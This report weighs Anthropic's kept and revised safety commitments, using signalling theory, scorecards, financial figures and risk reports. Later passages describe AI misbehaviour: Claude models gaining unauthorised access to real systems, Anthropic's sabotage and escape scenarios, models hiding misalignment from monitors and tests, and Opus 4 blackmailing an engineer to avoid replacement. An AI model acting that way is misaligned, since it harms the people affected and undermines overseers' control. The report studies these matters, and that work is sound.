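# Costly safety commitments Anthropic has kept, and what they show about its reliability

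## What Anthropic promised and how to tell whether a promise was kept

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, founded by former OpenAI staff, that develops the Claude family of language models. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in the company, can elect some of its directors and, in time, a majority of them. Since 2023 the company has published promises about how it will test, protect and release its models. Critics have accused it of failing to keep some of these promises and weakening others. It has also kept a number of them, and some of its safety decisions appear to have lost it money or customers, or caused delays.

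Anthropic's best-known promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI, first published on 19 September 2023. Anthropic was meant to put stronger protections in place before its models became capable of more dangerous things. It called the tiers of protection AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3, a stricter tier that includes filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic still promises to maintain those protections or better ones.

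The policy has been influential. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. The changelog in the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions of the policy, five of them from 2026. In the largest revision, version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it could not make its models safe enough.

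### Where the promises stand

Only some statements in the RSP are promises. In the current text, Anthropic uses "we will" for a fairly short list of undertakings, such as publishing periodic risk reports, keeping the ASL-3 protections and maintaining a channel for staff to report violations. A companion document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, contains goals that the company describes as "not hard commitments". The policy also includes recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic declines to follow unilaterally. A few undertakings depend on competitors. For example, Anthropic will delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. A reader who treats all of these statements as promises will count some as kept or broken when Anthropic never committed to them.

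The Usage Policy sets out what customers may do with Claude. Anthropic's transparency hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices, lists terrorism, child exploitation and deceptive election activity among the prohibited uses. These rules mainly bind customers. They are a promise by Anthropic only to the extent that it commits to enforcing them, including against customers it would like to keep.

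In July 2023 Anthropic and six other companies gave the White House eight voluntary commitments; nine more companies had signed by July 2024. The companies undertook to:

- test their models for dangerous capabilities, with both internal and external testers
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model
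- offer bounties or similar rewards to outsiders who report vulnerabilities
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what their models can do and where they fall short
- do research on risks to society
- apply AI to society's greatest challenges

Some of this is concrete, but other parts, such as the promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", are too vague for anyone to break.

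At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The core commitment is that each signatory will have a safety framework like Anthropic's RSP. Anthropic had published the RSP eight months earlier, so it had already done what this commitment required.

Finally, Anthropic has made some promises outside these documents. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by each future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. The RSP did not require this. Such promises are easy to lose track of because they are in launch documents rather than in a policy with a changelog.

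### Establishing that a promise was kept

In this report, a commitment is a public, dated statement by Anthropic that it will or will not do something, specific enough that an outsider could tell if the company broke it. Anthropic has kept a commitment if the commitment came due under its original wording, the company met it, and an outsider can check the evidence.

Checking whether Anthropic kept a promise starts with the dated wording, because summaries, including the company's own, tend to turn aims into promises and drop conditions. The RSP's text is easy to find, since Anthropic keeps the earlier versions online and, for most of the later ones, a marked-up copy showing the changes. If no dated wording exists, there is no commitment to test, even if the company behaved well.

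The next step is to establish the promise's condition and due date. A promise may fall due on a calendar date or when something happens, such as a model crossing a capability threshold. If the event has not happened, Anthropic has neither kept nor broken the promise. This matters most where Anthropic itself decides whether the condition holds. For example, it promised to delay development when it has a clear lead, but because it judges whether it has one, it could go years without delaying anything or breaking the promise.

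The next step is to find evidence that does not come from Anthropic alone. This is simple for a published document, because anyone can read it and newspapers will have reported when it came out. Promises about internal conduct are much harder to check, and an outsider needs an auditor, a government tester, a customer or a court record. Williams and Freund object that the new RSP still relies largely on self-reporting, with Anthropic setting its own goals and judging its own progress. The policy does provide for an outside review of procedural compliance roughly once a year, which would help if the findings are public.

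The last step is to check whether the wording changed before the promise came due. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished its most recent round of model evaluations three days after the three-month interval it had set itself. In the same update it lengthened the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed testing. The change may well have been sensible, but a round of tests completed in the fifth month would then meet the new policy and break the old one. A reader who checked only the policy in force would count that as a kept promise.

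Several other things are often mistaken for kept promises, including voluntary acts that nobody had promised. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic issued that report under version 3.0 of the RSP, which required outside review only when a report covered a "highly capable" model and had significant redactions. (Since a revision in April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review.) Anthropic had determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model at issue in that section, did not cross even a lower threshold under the old policy, so the review went beyond the company's obligations. The review reflects well on Anthropic's attitude to scrutiny, but it is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic does what it has bound itself to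 do, because Anthropic was free to skip it.

Complying with a law is different from keeping a voluntary promise, because a company that complies avoids a penalty, and its less scrupulous competitors have the same reason to comply. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53, a California statute on frontier AI, and other legal requirements. Anthropic describes the RSP as its voluntary policy and this framework as its legal one, but the two overlap in practice, and the law now requires some of what Anthropic first promised voluntarily.

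In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August 2026, Anthropic responded to incidents that summer in which Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Changes made in response to such incidents and the publicity around them may be expensive and right, but they cannot show that the company kept an earlier promise when it became inconvenient. The sabotage reports are a clearer example of a kept promise. Anthropic made the promise when it launched Opus 4.5, the condition that triggered it was met with Opus 4.6, and the company published that model's report on 10 February 2026.

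### The risk report promise, step by step

A Risk Report assesses the danger posed by Anthropic's models taken together. In version 3.0 of the RSP, effective 24 February 2026, the company promised to publish one every three to six months. Williams and Freund recorded the same interval within weeks, so there is an outside record of the original promise.

The interval starts with the first report. In its introduction, dated February 2026, Anthropic describes the report as part of implementing version 3 of the policy. That version took effect on 24 February, so the strictest reasonable deadline for the next report is 24 August 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, does not change this deadline, because it covers only one model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic promised a report on all publicly deployed models.

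The second Risk Report came out on 14 August, 171 days after 24 February and ten days before the deadline. The news site Axios covered it the same day in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the same date. The second headline suggests that neither outlet was trying to help Anthropic.

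The wording of the interval stayed the same through four revisions of the policy in the meantime, but the rule on what a report must cover changed. Version 3.4, effective 8 July, lets a report describe Anthropic's models and activities as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic explained that this would make its standard of thoroughness easier to meet, because a report would not have to take in very recent developments at short notice. The August report has a coverage date of 15 July, 30 days before it came out, so Anthropic used the full allowance it had given itself five weeks before publication. Outsiders cannot tell whether the report would have been late without it.

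Anthropic has kept this commitment on timing, though it has come due only once. The next report is due by 14 February 2027. On coverage, Anthropic met a standard that it had relaxed shortly before the deadline. Neither finding shows whether the reports are good. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this part of the February report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic may also have had to do some of the work anyway, since Williams and Freund note that the information in the reports looks broadly consistent with what companies are already expected to provide under SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice.

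### The public scorecards

Readers who don't want to check every promise themselves can use two public scorecards. In the first, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. For all 16 signatories, they looked for public evidence up to 31 December 2024 that the company had done what each indicator described. Two authors scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 judgements. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

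Anthropic scored 80.0%, or 24 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, the average was 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Only Anthropic disclosed an insider risk programme as part of its security for model weights, a commitment on which 11 of the 16 companies scored nothing.

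To treat every company alike, Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published and excluded journalism, leaks and outside analysis. As a result, a company may score zero for a promise it kept in private, and a score of one relies on the company's own word. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even where the company's other conduct contradicted it. The score is best read as a measure of how much a company has said about its compliance, and the method almost guarantees that it fails the test of independent evidence.

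The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' safety practices in general, whether or not the companies promised them. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of outside experts to grade the companies. For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, seven reviewers graded nine companies across six domains and 37 indicators. They used public material and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each reviewer chose their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades and kept individual grades confidential.

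Anthropic received a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. That was the highest overall grade, and Future of Life Institute published these results for the top three companies:

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
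| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall | C+ | C | C |

Anthropic's best grade is for information sharing and its worst is for existential safety, which covers keeping control of very advanced systems. The panel also criticised its military work, and the institute advised it to reverse its retreat from the pause pledge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the retreat across AI companies rather than Anthropic's first place. The evidence stops in early June, so the grades don't reflect the August risk report or the summer's incidents.

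Neither scorecard measures what a company gave up to meet each item. In the White House study, every indicator is worth one point. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a company that sells a model wants buyers to know its abilities. Anthropic also received all four points for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many companies met that commitment only because they made no models that generate them, and Claude's output is essentially text. The index's reviewers grade practice against an absolute standard, so a safeguard that lost a company a large contract can earn the same grade as one that its customers were already asking for.

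## How much a kept promise reveals, given what it cost

Even a company with no interest in safety would keep promises that require no sacrifice, and the scorecards don't account for this. Economists and political scientists have studied when an action reveals something about whoever took it. They use the term "costly signal" for an action that does so because it requires a sacrifice.

### Spence's job market

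In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how an employer can judge applicants' ability before hiring them. The employer can't observe ability directly, and every applicant has a reason to claim it. Spence showed that education can distinguish able applicants from less able ones even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to acquire.

In his example, an applicant from the less able group is worth 1 to the employer and an applicant from the more able group is worth 2. Acquiring y units of education costs the less able y and the more able y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y* raises an applicant's pay by 1. The less able won't get that much education if y* is greater than 1, and the more able will if y*/2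 is less than 1, so any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the two groups. If y* is 1.5, for example, gaining the extra 1 would cost the less able 1.5 but costs the more able only 0.75.

The same reasoning applies to safety promises. A reliable company, in this sense, keeps them even when breaking them would be more profitable, while an unreliable one keeps them only when doing so is profitable. Keeping a promise distinguishes the two if being believed is worth more than the promise costs the reliable company but less than it would cost the unreliable one.

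The same promise can cost one company less than another, even if both would lose the same money by refusing a contract or delaying a model. A company that cares about safety also gets something it wants in return, a lower chance of causing harm. Spence's definition of cost is broad enough to include this kind of difference.

A signal can fail because everyone sends it. In one of Spence's stable outcomes, everyone acquires the education because employers would think less of anyone without it, so employers learn nothing from it. AI safety frameworks may be heading that way. Anthropic's was unusual in 2023, but so many companies have since adopted something similar that we can no longer infer much from a company having one. A signal can also fail because it costs too much. If applicants could buy only one or three units of education, one unit would not distinguish the able applicants, and three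 would cost them more than the extra pay. Similarly, if a company has not made some enormous sacrifice, that is only weak evidence against it, because a reliable company might not have made the sacrifice either.

Spence's model fits Anthropic imperfectly. His job applicants enter the market so rarely that they have no reason to build a reputation for honest signalling, whereas Anthropic makes promises every few months to the same customers, staff and governments. An unreliable company in that position might keep a costly promise now so that people believe it later, when more is at stake. Because the company benefits more from being believed, it must give up more to keep a promise before observers can rule out self-interest.

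### Four ways of paying

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon studied how leaders convince other states that they mean what they say. They can sink costs by spending money up front, for example by mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that their domestic audience will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. He also pointed out that the logic that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't always hold in real crises.

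Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types differ in two respects: when the signaller pays, and whether the cost depends on what the signaller does later. Combining these gives four types, two of them new. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in its brief *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which is the source of the examples here:

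| Type | When the cost falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the company pays if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the company can offset them by following through | Investments in more interpretable models |

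Real actions often mix these types. Quek's example is a military base abroad, which costs money to build and more every year to maintain. CSET's example from the AI industry is Anthropic's delay of Claude in 2022, which CSET classed as an instalment cost.

CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down. This definition fits tying hands but leaves out sunk and instalment costs, which the sender incurs even if it keeps its word. For judging Anthropic, a costly signal is better defined as an action from which observers can learn something about the company because a different kind of company would have found it too costly.

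Most of Anthropic's promises are easy to make and bind the company only if someone notices a breach and penalizes it. The size of that penalty is uncertain. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and its quarterly revenue then rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. That growth had other causes, and dropping the pledge may have damaged the company's standing with its staff or with governments, but the revenue shows no sign that customers punished it. If they didn't, fear of losing customers can't explain why Anthropic keeps other promises of this kind, which makes the expensive ones it does keep somewhat better evidence of reliability.

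Quek also tested how people respond to the four types by asking 1,707 American adults in December 2017 to judge a fictional country's threat to go to war over territory. The cost of the threat was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. With sunk costs, instalment costs and tied hands, only the high cost made the threat more believable. With reducible costs, a low cost did too. The experiment measured perceptions of an invented threat, so it can't show which signals are accurate, but it is encouraging that people mostly ignored the low-cost ones.

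The finding on reducible costs should be applied to AI with care. A company that invests in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may be more likely to keep later safety promises because the research makes them cheaper to keep. But if the research also improves its product, the company recovers its money whether or not it keeps those promises, so the investment is weaker evidence of its intentions.

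### Working out the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much an act should change a reader's mind. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of reliability afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance that a reliable company would do this ÷ chance that an unreliable company would do this)

The numbers in this example are invented, since nobody knows the true ones. Suppose a reader starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that a company is reliable. The company then does something that requires little sacrifice, and that 98% of reliable companies and 90% of unreliable ones would have done. Dividing 0.98 by 0.90 gives about 1.09, so the reader's odds rise only slightly, to 1.09 to 1, or a probability of about 52%.

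If the company instead does something expensive, which 70% of reliable companies and 20% of unreliable ones would have done, the ratio is 3.5, and the probability that the company is reliable rises from 50% to about 78%. A reliable company is less likely to do the expensive thing than the cheap one, but doing it is much better evidence of reliability because so few unreliable companies would.

Breaking a promise is stronger evidence of unreliability when the promise was easy to keep. If a reliable company has a 2% chance of breaking an easy promise and an unreliable one has a 10% chance, a break lowers the probability that the company is reliable from 50% to about 17%. Breaking a hard promise lowers it only to about 27%. Easy promises are therefore worth checking, even though keeping one proves little.

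In this example, about 15 cheap acts would be as strong evidence as the one expensive act, but only if the cheap acts were independent of one another for a given kind of company. They rarely are, because the same commercial motive can explain all of them. For example, a company that publishes safety documents to reassure large customers will publish many of them. Any scorecard that counts indicators, including the one for the White House commitments, has this problem.

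The starting probability also matters. After the expensive act, a sceptic who began at 20% would be at about 47% and an admirer who began at 80% would be at 93%, so they could still disagree about Anthropic even if they agreed completely about the evidence.

### Five questions to ask of each case

In practice the hard part is estimating how likely each kind of company was to act as Anthropic did. Five questions help:

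1. Did Anthropic promise to do this beforehand?
2. What was the net cost?
3. Did the company foresee the cost, and could it have avoided it?
4. Would a purely profit-seeking company have done the same?
5. Does the behaviour carry over to other kinds of promise?

Any large company does some admirable things in a year, and it can publicise those without mentioning the ones it decided against. A promise made in advance makes this selection harder, because outsiders can also see when the company fails to do what it said. An expensive act that the company never promised can still be good evidence of what it values.

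Net cost is what an action cost minus what it earned, such as reputation, customers or legal protection. Spence observed that if education is too productive relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal. Protecting model weights may be a weak signal for the same reason. It is expensive, but the weights are the basis of Anthropic's business, so a company that cared only about money would guard them too. Reputational gains are hard to price, so an honest estimate of net cost will often be a wide range. The estimate should also rest on what the company could have expected at the time. Good publicity from a decision lowers its net cost only if the company had reason to expect it.

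Likewise, if a company loses a customer over a step it expected to be harmless, the loss shows bad luck or poor judgement more than commitment. What the company does next is more informative, because by then it knows about the loss and can still change course. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. But a company need not intend to signal, just as Spence's applicants need not think of themselves as signalling. They only have to take the costs and rewards into account when they choose.

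The cost also has to be avoidable for a kept promise to reveal much. If a law or court order left Anthropic no choice, a reliable and an unreliable company would have acted alike, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and keeping the promise is little evidence of reliability. Anthropic can usually avoid the cost of a voluntary promise by rewriting it, so keeping a costly one unchanged is stronger evidence. But if the company rewrites promises often, the ones that survive to their due date may be the ones that cost little to keep.

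The hardest question is usually whether a profit-seeking company would have done the same thing. One way to judge is to look at what competitors did under similar pressure. If they all acted alike, as the White House signatories did in reporting their models' capabilities, the act is very little evidence of any one company's reliability. If Anthropic acted alone, the evidence is stronger but still not conclusive. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, some of which may pay more for a cautious supplier, so a step that loses money for a competitor could be profitable for Anthropic. A profit-seeking company can also accept a loss this year to protect its reputation five years from now. It is therefore rarely safe to assume there is almost no chance that an unreliable company would have done the same.

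Evidence about one kind of promise may not apply to another, and it carries over best when the two are similarly tempting to break. Spence made a similar point about job qualifications. A qualification can signal ability for one type of work and not another, because how hard it is to get may depend on only one of the skills involved. Publishing a risk report on time is reasonable evidence that Anthropic will publish the next one, but poor evidence that it would stop training a model while its competitors continued, since that could cost thousands of times more.

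### Anthropic's revenue and its share offering

A cost means little unless we know how much the company could afford when it made the decision. The best source is the prospectus (S-1) that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public. The figures up to June 2026 come from that filing, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). The third-quarter figures come from the amended version of 2 November, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

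| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $567 million |

The prospectus also gives a much larger figure, a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but it is the wrong one to compare with the cost of a safety decision. About $72.4 billion of the loss is a non-cash accounting charge, recorded because Anthropic's rising valuation made its convertible notes and similar instruments more valuable.

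Anthropic's revenue grew so fast during 2025 that the annual total is a poor guide to any particular month. The company took in $787 million in the second quarter, according to Fortune (2026), and $1.38 billion in the third, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). Subtracting ABC Color's nine-month total from the annual figure leaves about $2.04 billion for the fourth.

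News reports more often give a run rate, which takes revenue over a recent short period and scales it up to a full year:

| Date | Annualised run rate |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | About $1 billion |
| August 2025 | $5 billion |
| October 2025 | Close to $7 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| May 2026 | $47 billion |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion |

The first two figures are Anthropic's own, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025). The October figure comes from a Reuters report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Aims To Nearly Triple Its Annualized Revenue To $26 Billion* (2025), and the next two come from MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. The July figure is less certain because, although Hindustan Times (2026) attributes it to Anthropic, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) found no company statement of revenue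 after the one in May.

Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic left the run rate blank in the first public version of its prospectus, so the reported run rates can't be checked there. But multiplying quarterly revenue by four gives $46 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $68 billion for the third, so the reported run rates are at least plausible.

This growth changes what counts as expensive. A hypothetical $10 million safety measure would have used up about 89 days of revenue in 2023, 19 hours' worth in 2025 and less than an hour and a half's worth in the third quarter of 2026. A bounty or outside test that was a real sacrifice in 2023 may now be negligible, so each cost is best compared with revenue at the time of the decision.

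Refusing a customer has also become cheaper in one sense, as a share of revenue. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026), more than 11,900 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year brought in $12 billion in the first half of 2026. They averaged about $1 million each, or less than 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue for the period. But about 250 customers had each spent at least $10 million over the 12 months to September.

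The lost growth could have cost far more. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. A customer it refused in 2025 might have been worth many times its initial contract by late 2026. Anthropic probably didn't expect growth on that scale, so only part of this counts as a cost it knowingly accepted.

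Anthropic can now absorb large one-off losses. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But it has also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. A long pause in releasing models would put those payments at risk in a way that refusing a contract would not.

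Anthropic has since gone public, pricing its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 and starting to trade on the Nasdaq the next day. The company and some existing holders sold about 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, a record. Outside shareholders can't force the company to abandon an expensive promise, because the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders and the trust therefore remain mostly responsible for whether such promises are kept.

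Chief executive Dario Amodei made a new promise on the first day of trading. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident they are safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure. This is an attempt to bind the company in front of its new investors. But the promise has no date or threshold, and Anthropic decides when it is confident enough, so an outsider would struggle to show that the company had broken it.

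Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on Substack, concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and would not slow development unilaterally.

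## Capability, safeguards and risk reports

Anthropic has probably had more chances to keep its promises about publishing than its other promises, because every major model comes with a new document. Until February 2026, its safety policy required Anthropic to assess what each model could do and whether the protections were strong enough. Since then, Anthropic has also had to state how much risk its models pose overall.

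### What Anthropic has to write, and who approves it

Anthropic introduced two reports in version 2 of the RSP, which took effect on 15 October 2024. In a capability report, staff had to make the case that a model was still far enough from each capability threshold, a level of ability that called for stronger protections. If they couldn't, they had to show in a safeguards report that the stronger protections were in place and sufficient. A full assessment was due after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model's training, or after six months of improvements to a finished model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the case was good enough.

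According to the changelog in its current policy, Anthropic committed to maintaining a public page with overviews of these reports. It never promised to publish the reports in full. An outsider could check that an overview existed, but not whether it accurately reflected the full report.

Version 3 is stricter, because the promise now covers the published document itself. In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to:

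- set out each threat, with evidence about what its models can do and how they behave
- describe its protections and how well they work
- assess the remaining risk, for each threat and overall
- explain whether the benefits justify that risk
- report noteworthy cases in which its protections departed from what it described last time

The last item is the most demanding because it requires Anthropic to publish its own failures. Between regular reports, Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

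Anthropic can redact material to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose that each redaction exists. It must also give an unredacted copy to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. Before July, everyone with regular clearance was entitled to an unredacted copy.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still approve the reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust need to approve one only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

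### What Anthropic published, and when

By October 2024 Anthropic had published overviews of its assessments of Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also admitted that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step. Staff had recorded this in an internal capability report, so outsiders learned of it only because Anthropic told them.

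When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a system card and a report on the new ASL-3 protections the same day. Earlier that spring, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

Anthropic then began writing about sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) finished the main draft of a pilot report on 20 August 2025 and released it ten weeks later. Nobody was owed this report. The policy demanded a case of this kind only once a model crossed a threshold for automating research, and none had. These are the main reports since then:

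| Published | Document | Source of the obligation | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Pilot sabotage risk report | None | No deadline |
| 10 February 2026 | Sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Promise at the launch of Opus 4.5 | No deadline; came after the system card |
| February 2026 | First Risk Report | RSP version 3.0 | Started the six-month clock |
| 7 April 2026 | Alignment risk update on Claude Mythos Preview | Promise at the launch of Opus 4.5 | No deadline |
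| 14 August 2026 | Second Risk Report | RSP version 3.0 | Ten days before the deadline |

Nothing in the table is late, although only the last report had a firm deadline. Anthropic corrected the April update within three days, clarifying that its staff had tried to defeat one key component of the system that monitors training, not the whole system. The difference matters to anyone relying on the monitoring, and Anthropic logged the change openly.

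The explainer *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that the August report's coverage date, 15 July, falls before the release of Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 came out later that month, so the report omitted a model that customers were already using. Anthropic would have had to include it under the wording in force until 8 July, which called for a report on all publicly deployed models.

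The promise Anthropic made with Opus 4.5 has also become harder to check, because the company now assesses several models together in its Risk Reports. That seems a fair way to meet the promise for Mythos 5, which the August report covers in detail, but it is unclear how the promise applies to models released between reports.

### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 starts with experience of earlier models, turns to tests of the new one, and then argues that the model couldn't have undermined those tests. The most developed version of this reasoning is in the misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026).

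Anthropic calls a model misaligned if something in its processing could influence its output and would strike a reasonable person who fully understood the situation as unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic trains the model on. Honest mistakes don't count. Anthropic considers eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, planting back doors in code, poisoning the training data of later models and escaping from the company's computers.

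It then divides misalignment into three kinds. Some is already known. Some might be hidden but pervasive, meaning that it would affect a model's behaviour across a broad range of situations. The rest might be hidden and appear only in particular contexts. Anthropic breaks down the risk from each kind in the same way:

expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

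The total is the sum over the three kinds. Anthropic supports a low total with these claims:

1. The models are probably poor at acting covertly. In tests they struggle to reason without writing it down, to leave things out of their written reasoning and to disguise what they do.
2. The misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.
3. Severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have stayed hidden, given experience with earlier models, what Anthropic knows about how it trained these ones and the results of its behavioural tests.
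4. Misalignment confined to particular contexts is harder to rule out, but the expected harm is still low.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. A model would have to think about sabotage often enough for monitors to catch it at least once.
6. Safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from hidden, pervasive misalignment.
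7. The eight scenarios are an adequate guide to what could go wrong.

Anthropic treats deliberately planted misalignment as a separate risk and rates it "low". It thought the argument as a whole probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made Anthropic less certain.

The formula is sound, but its terms aren't independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 2% chance of hidden, pervasive misalignment and that safeguards normally prevent 80% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.4% of the potential harm. But a model that had hidden its misalignment throughout testing would probably be good at hiding from monitors too. If safeguards then prevented only 10% of the harm, the expected harm would be 1.8%, four and a half times as high.

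In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the sixth claim for this reason. Anthropic concedes that if the first claim were wrong, many of the others would fail too. The first claim rests on tests, and a model that recognised a test could hide its abilities, although Mowshowitz is somewhat reassured by separate evidence from inside the models.

He also doubts that the eight scenarios are enough, because they concentrate on deliberate harm, whereas in OpenAI's incidents that summer its agents mostly caused damage as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. He still agrees with the overall rating of low. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR also agreed with the rating, though it questioned the method.

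The argument is useful to critics because it is specific enough to dispute. Anthropic could have issued only a rating and a few reassuring paragraphs, which would have given outsiders much less to object to.

### The blackmail tests

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values, Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model little choice except to blackmail the engineer or accept replacement.

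Nobody could have forced Anthropic to put this result in its launch document, on the day it most wanted good coverage. A company that cared only about sales could have left the scenario out and waited for someone else to think of it. Outsiders might well have found the behaviour eventually, since anyone with access to the model could have built a similar test and many researchers look for this kind of behaviour.

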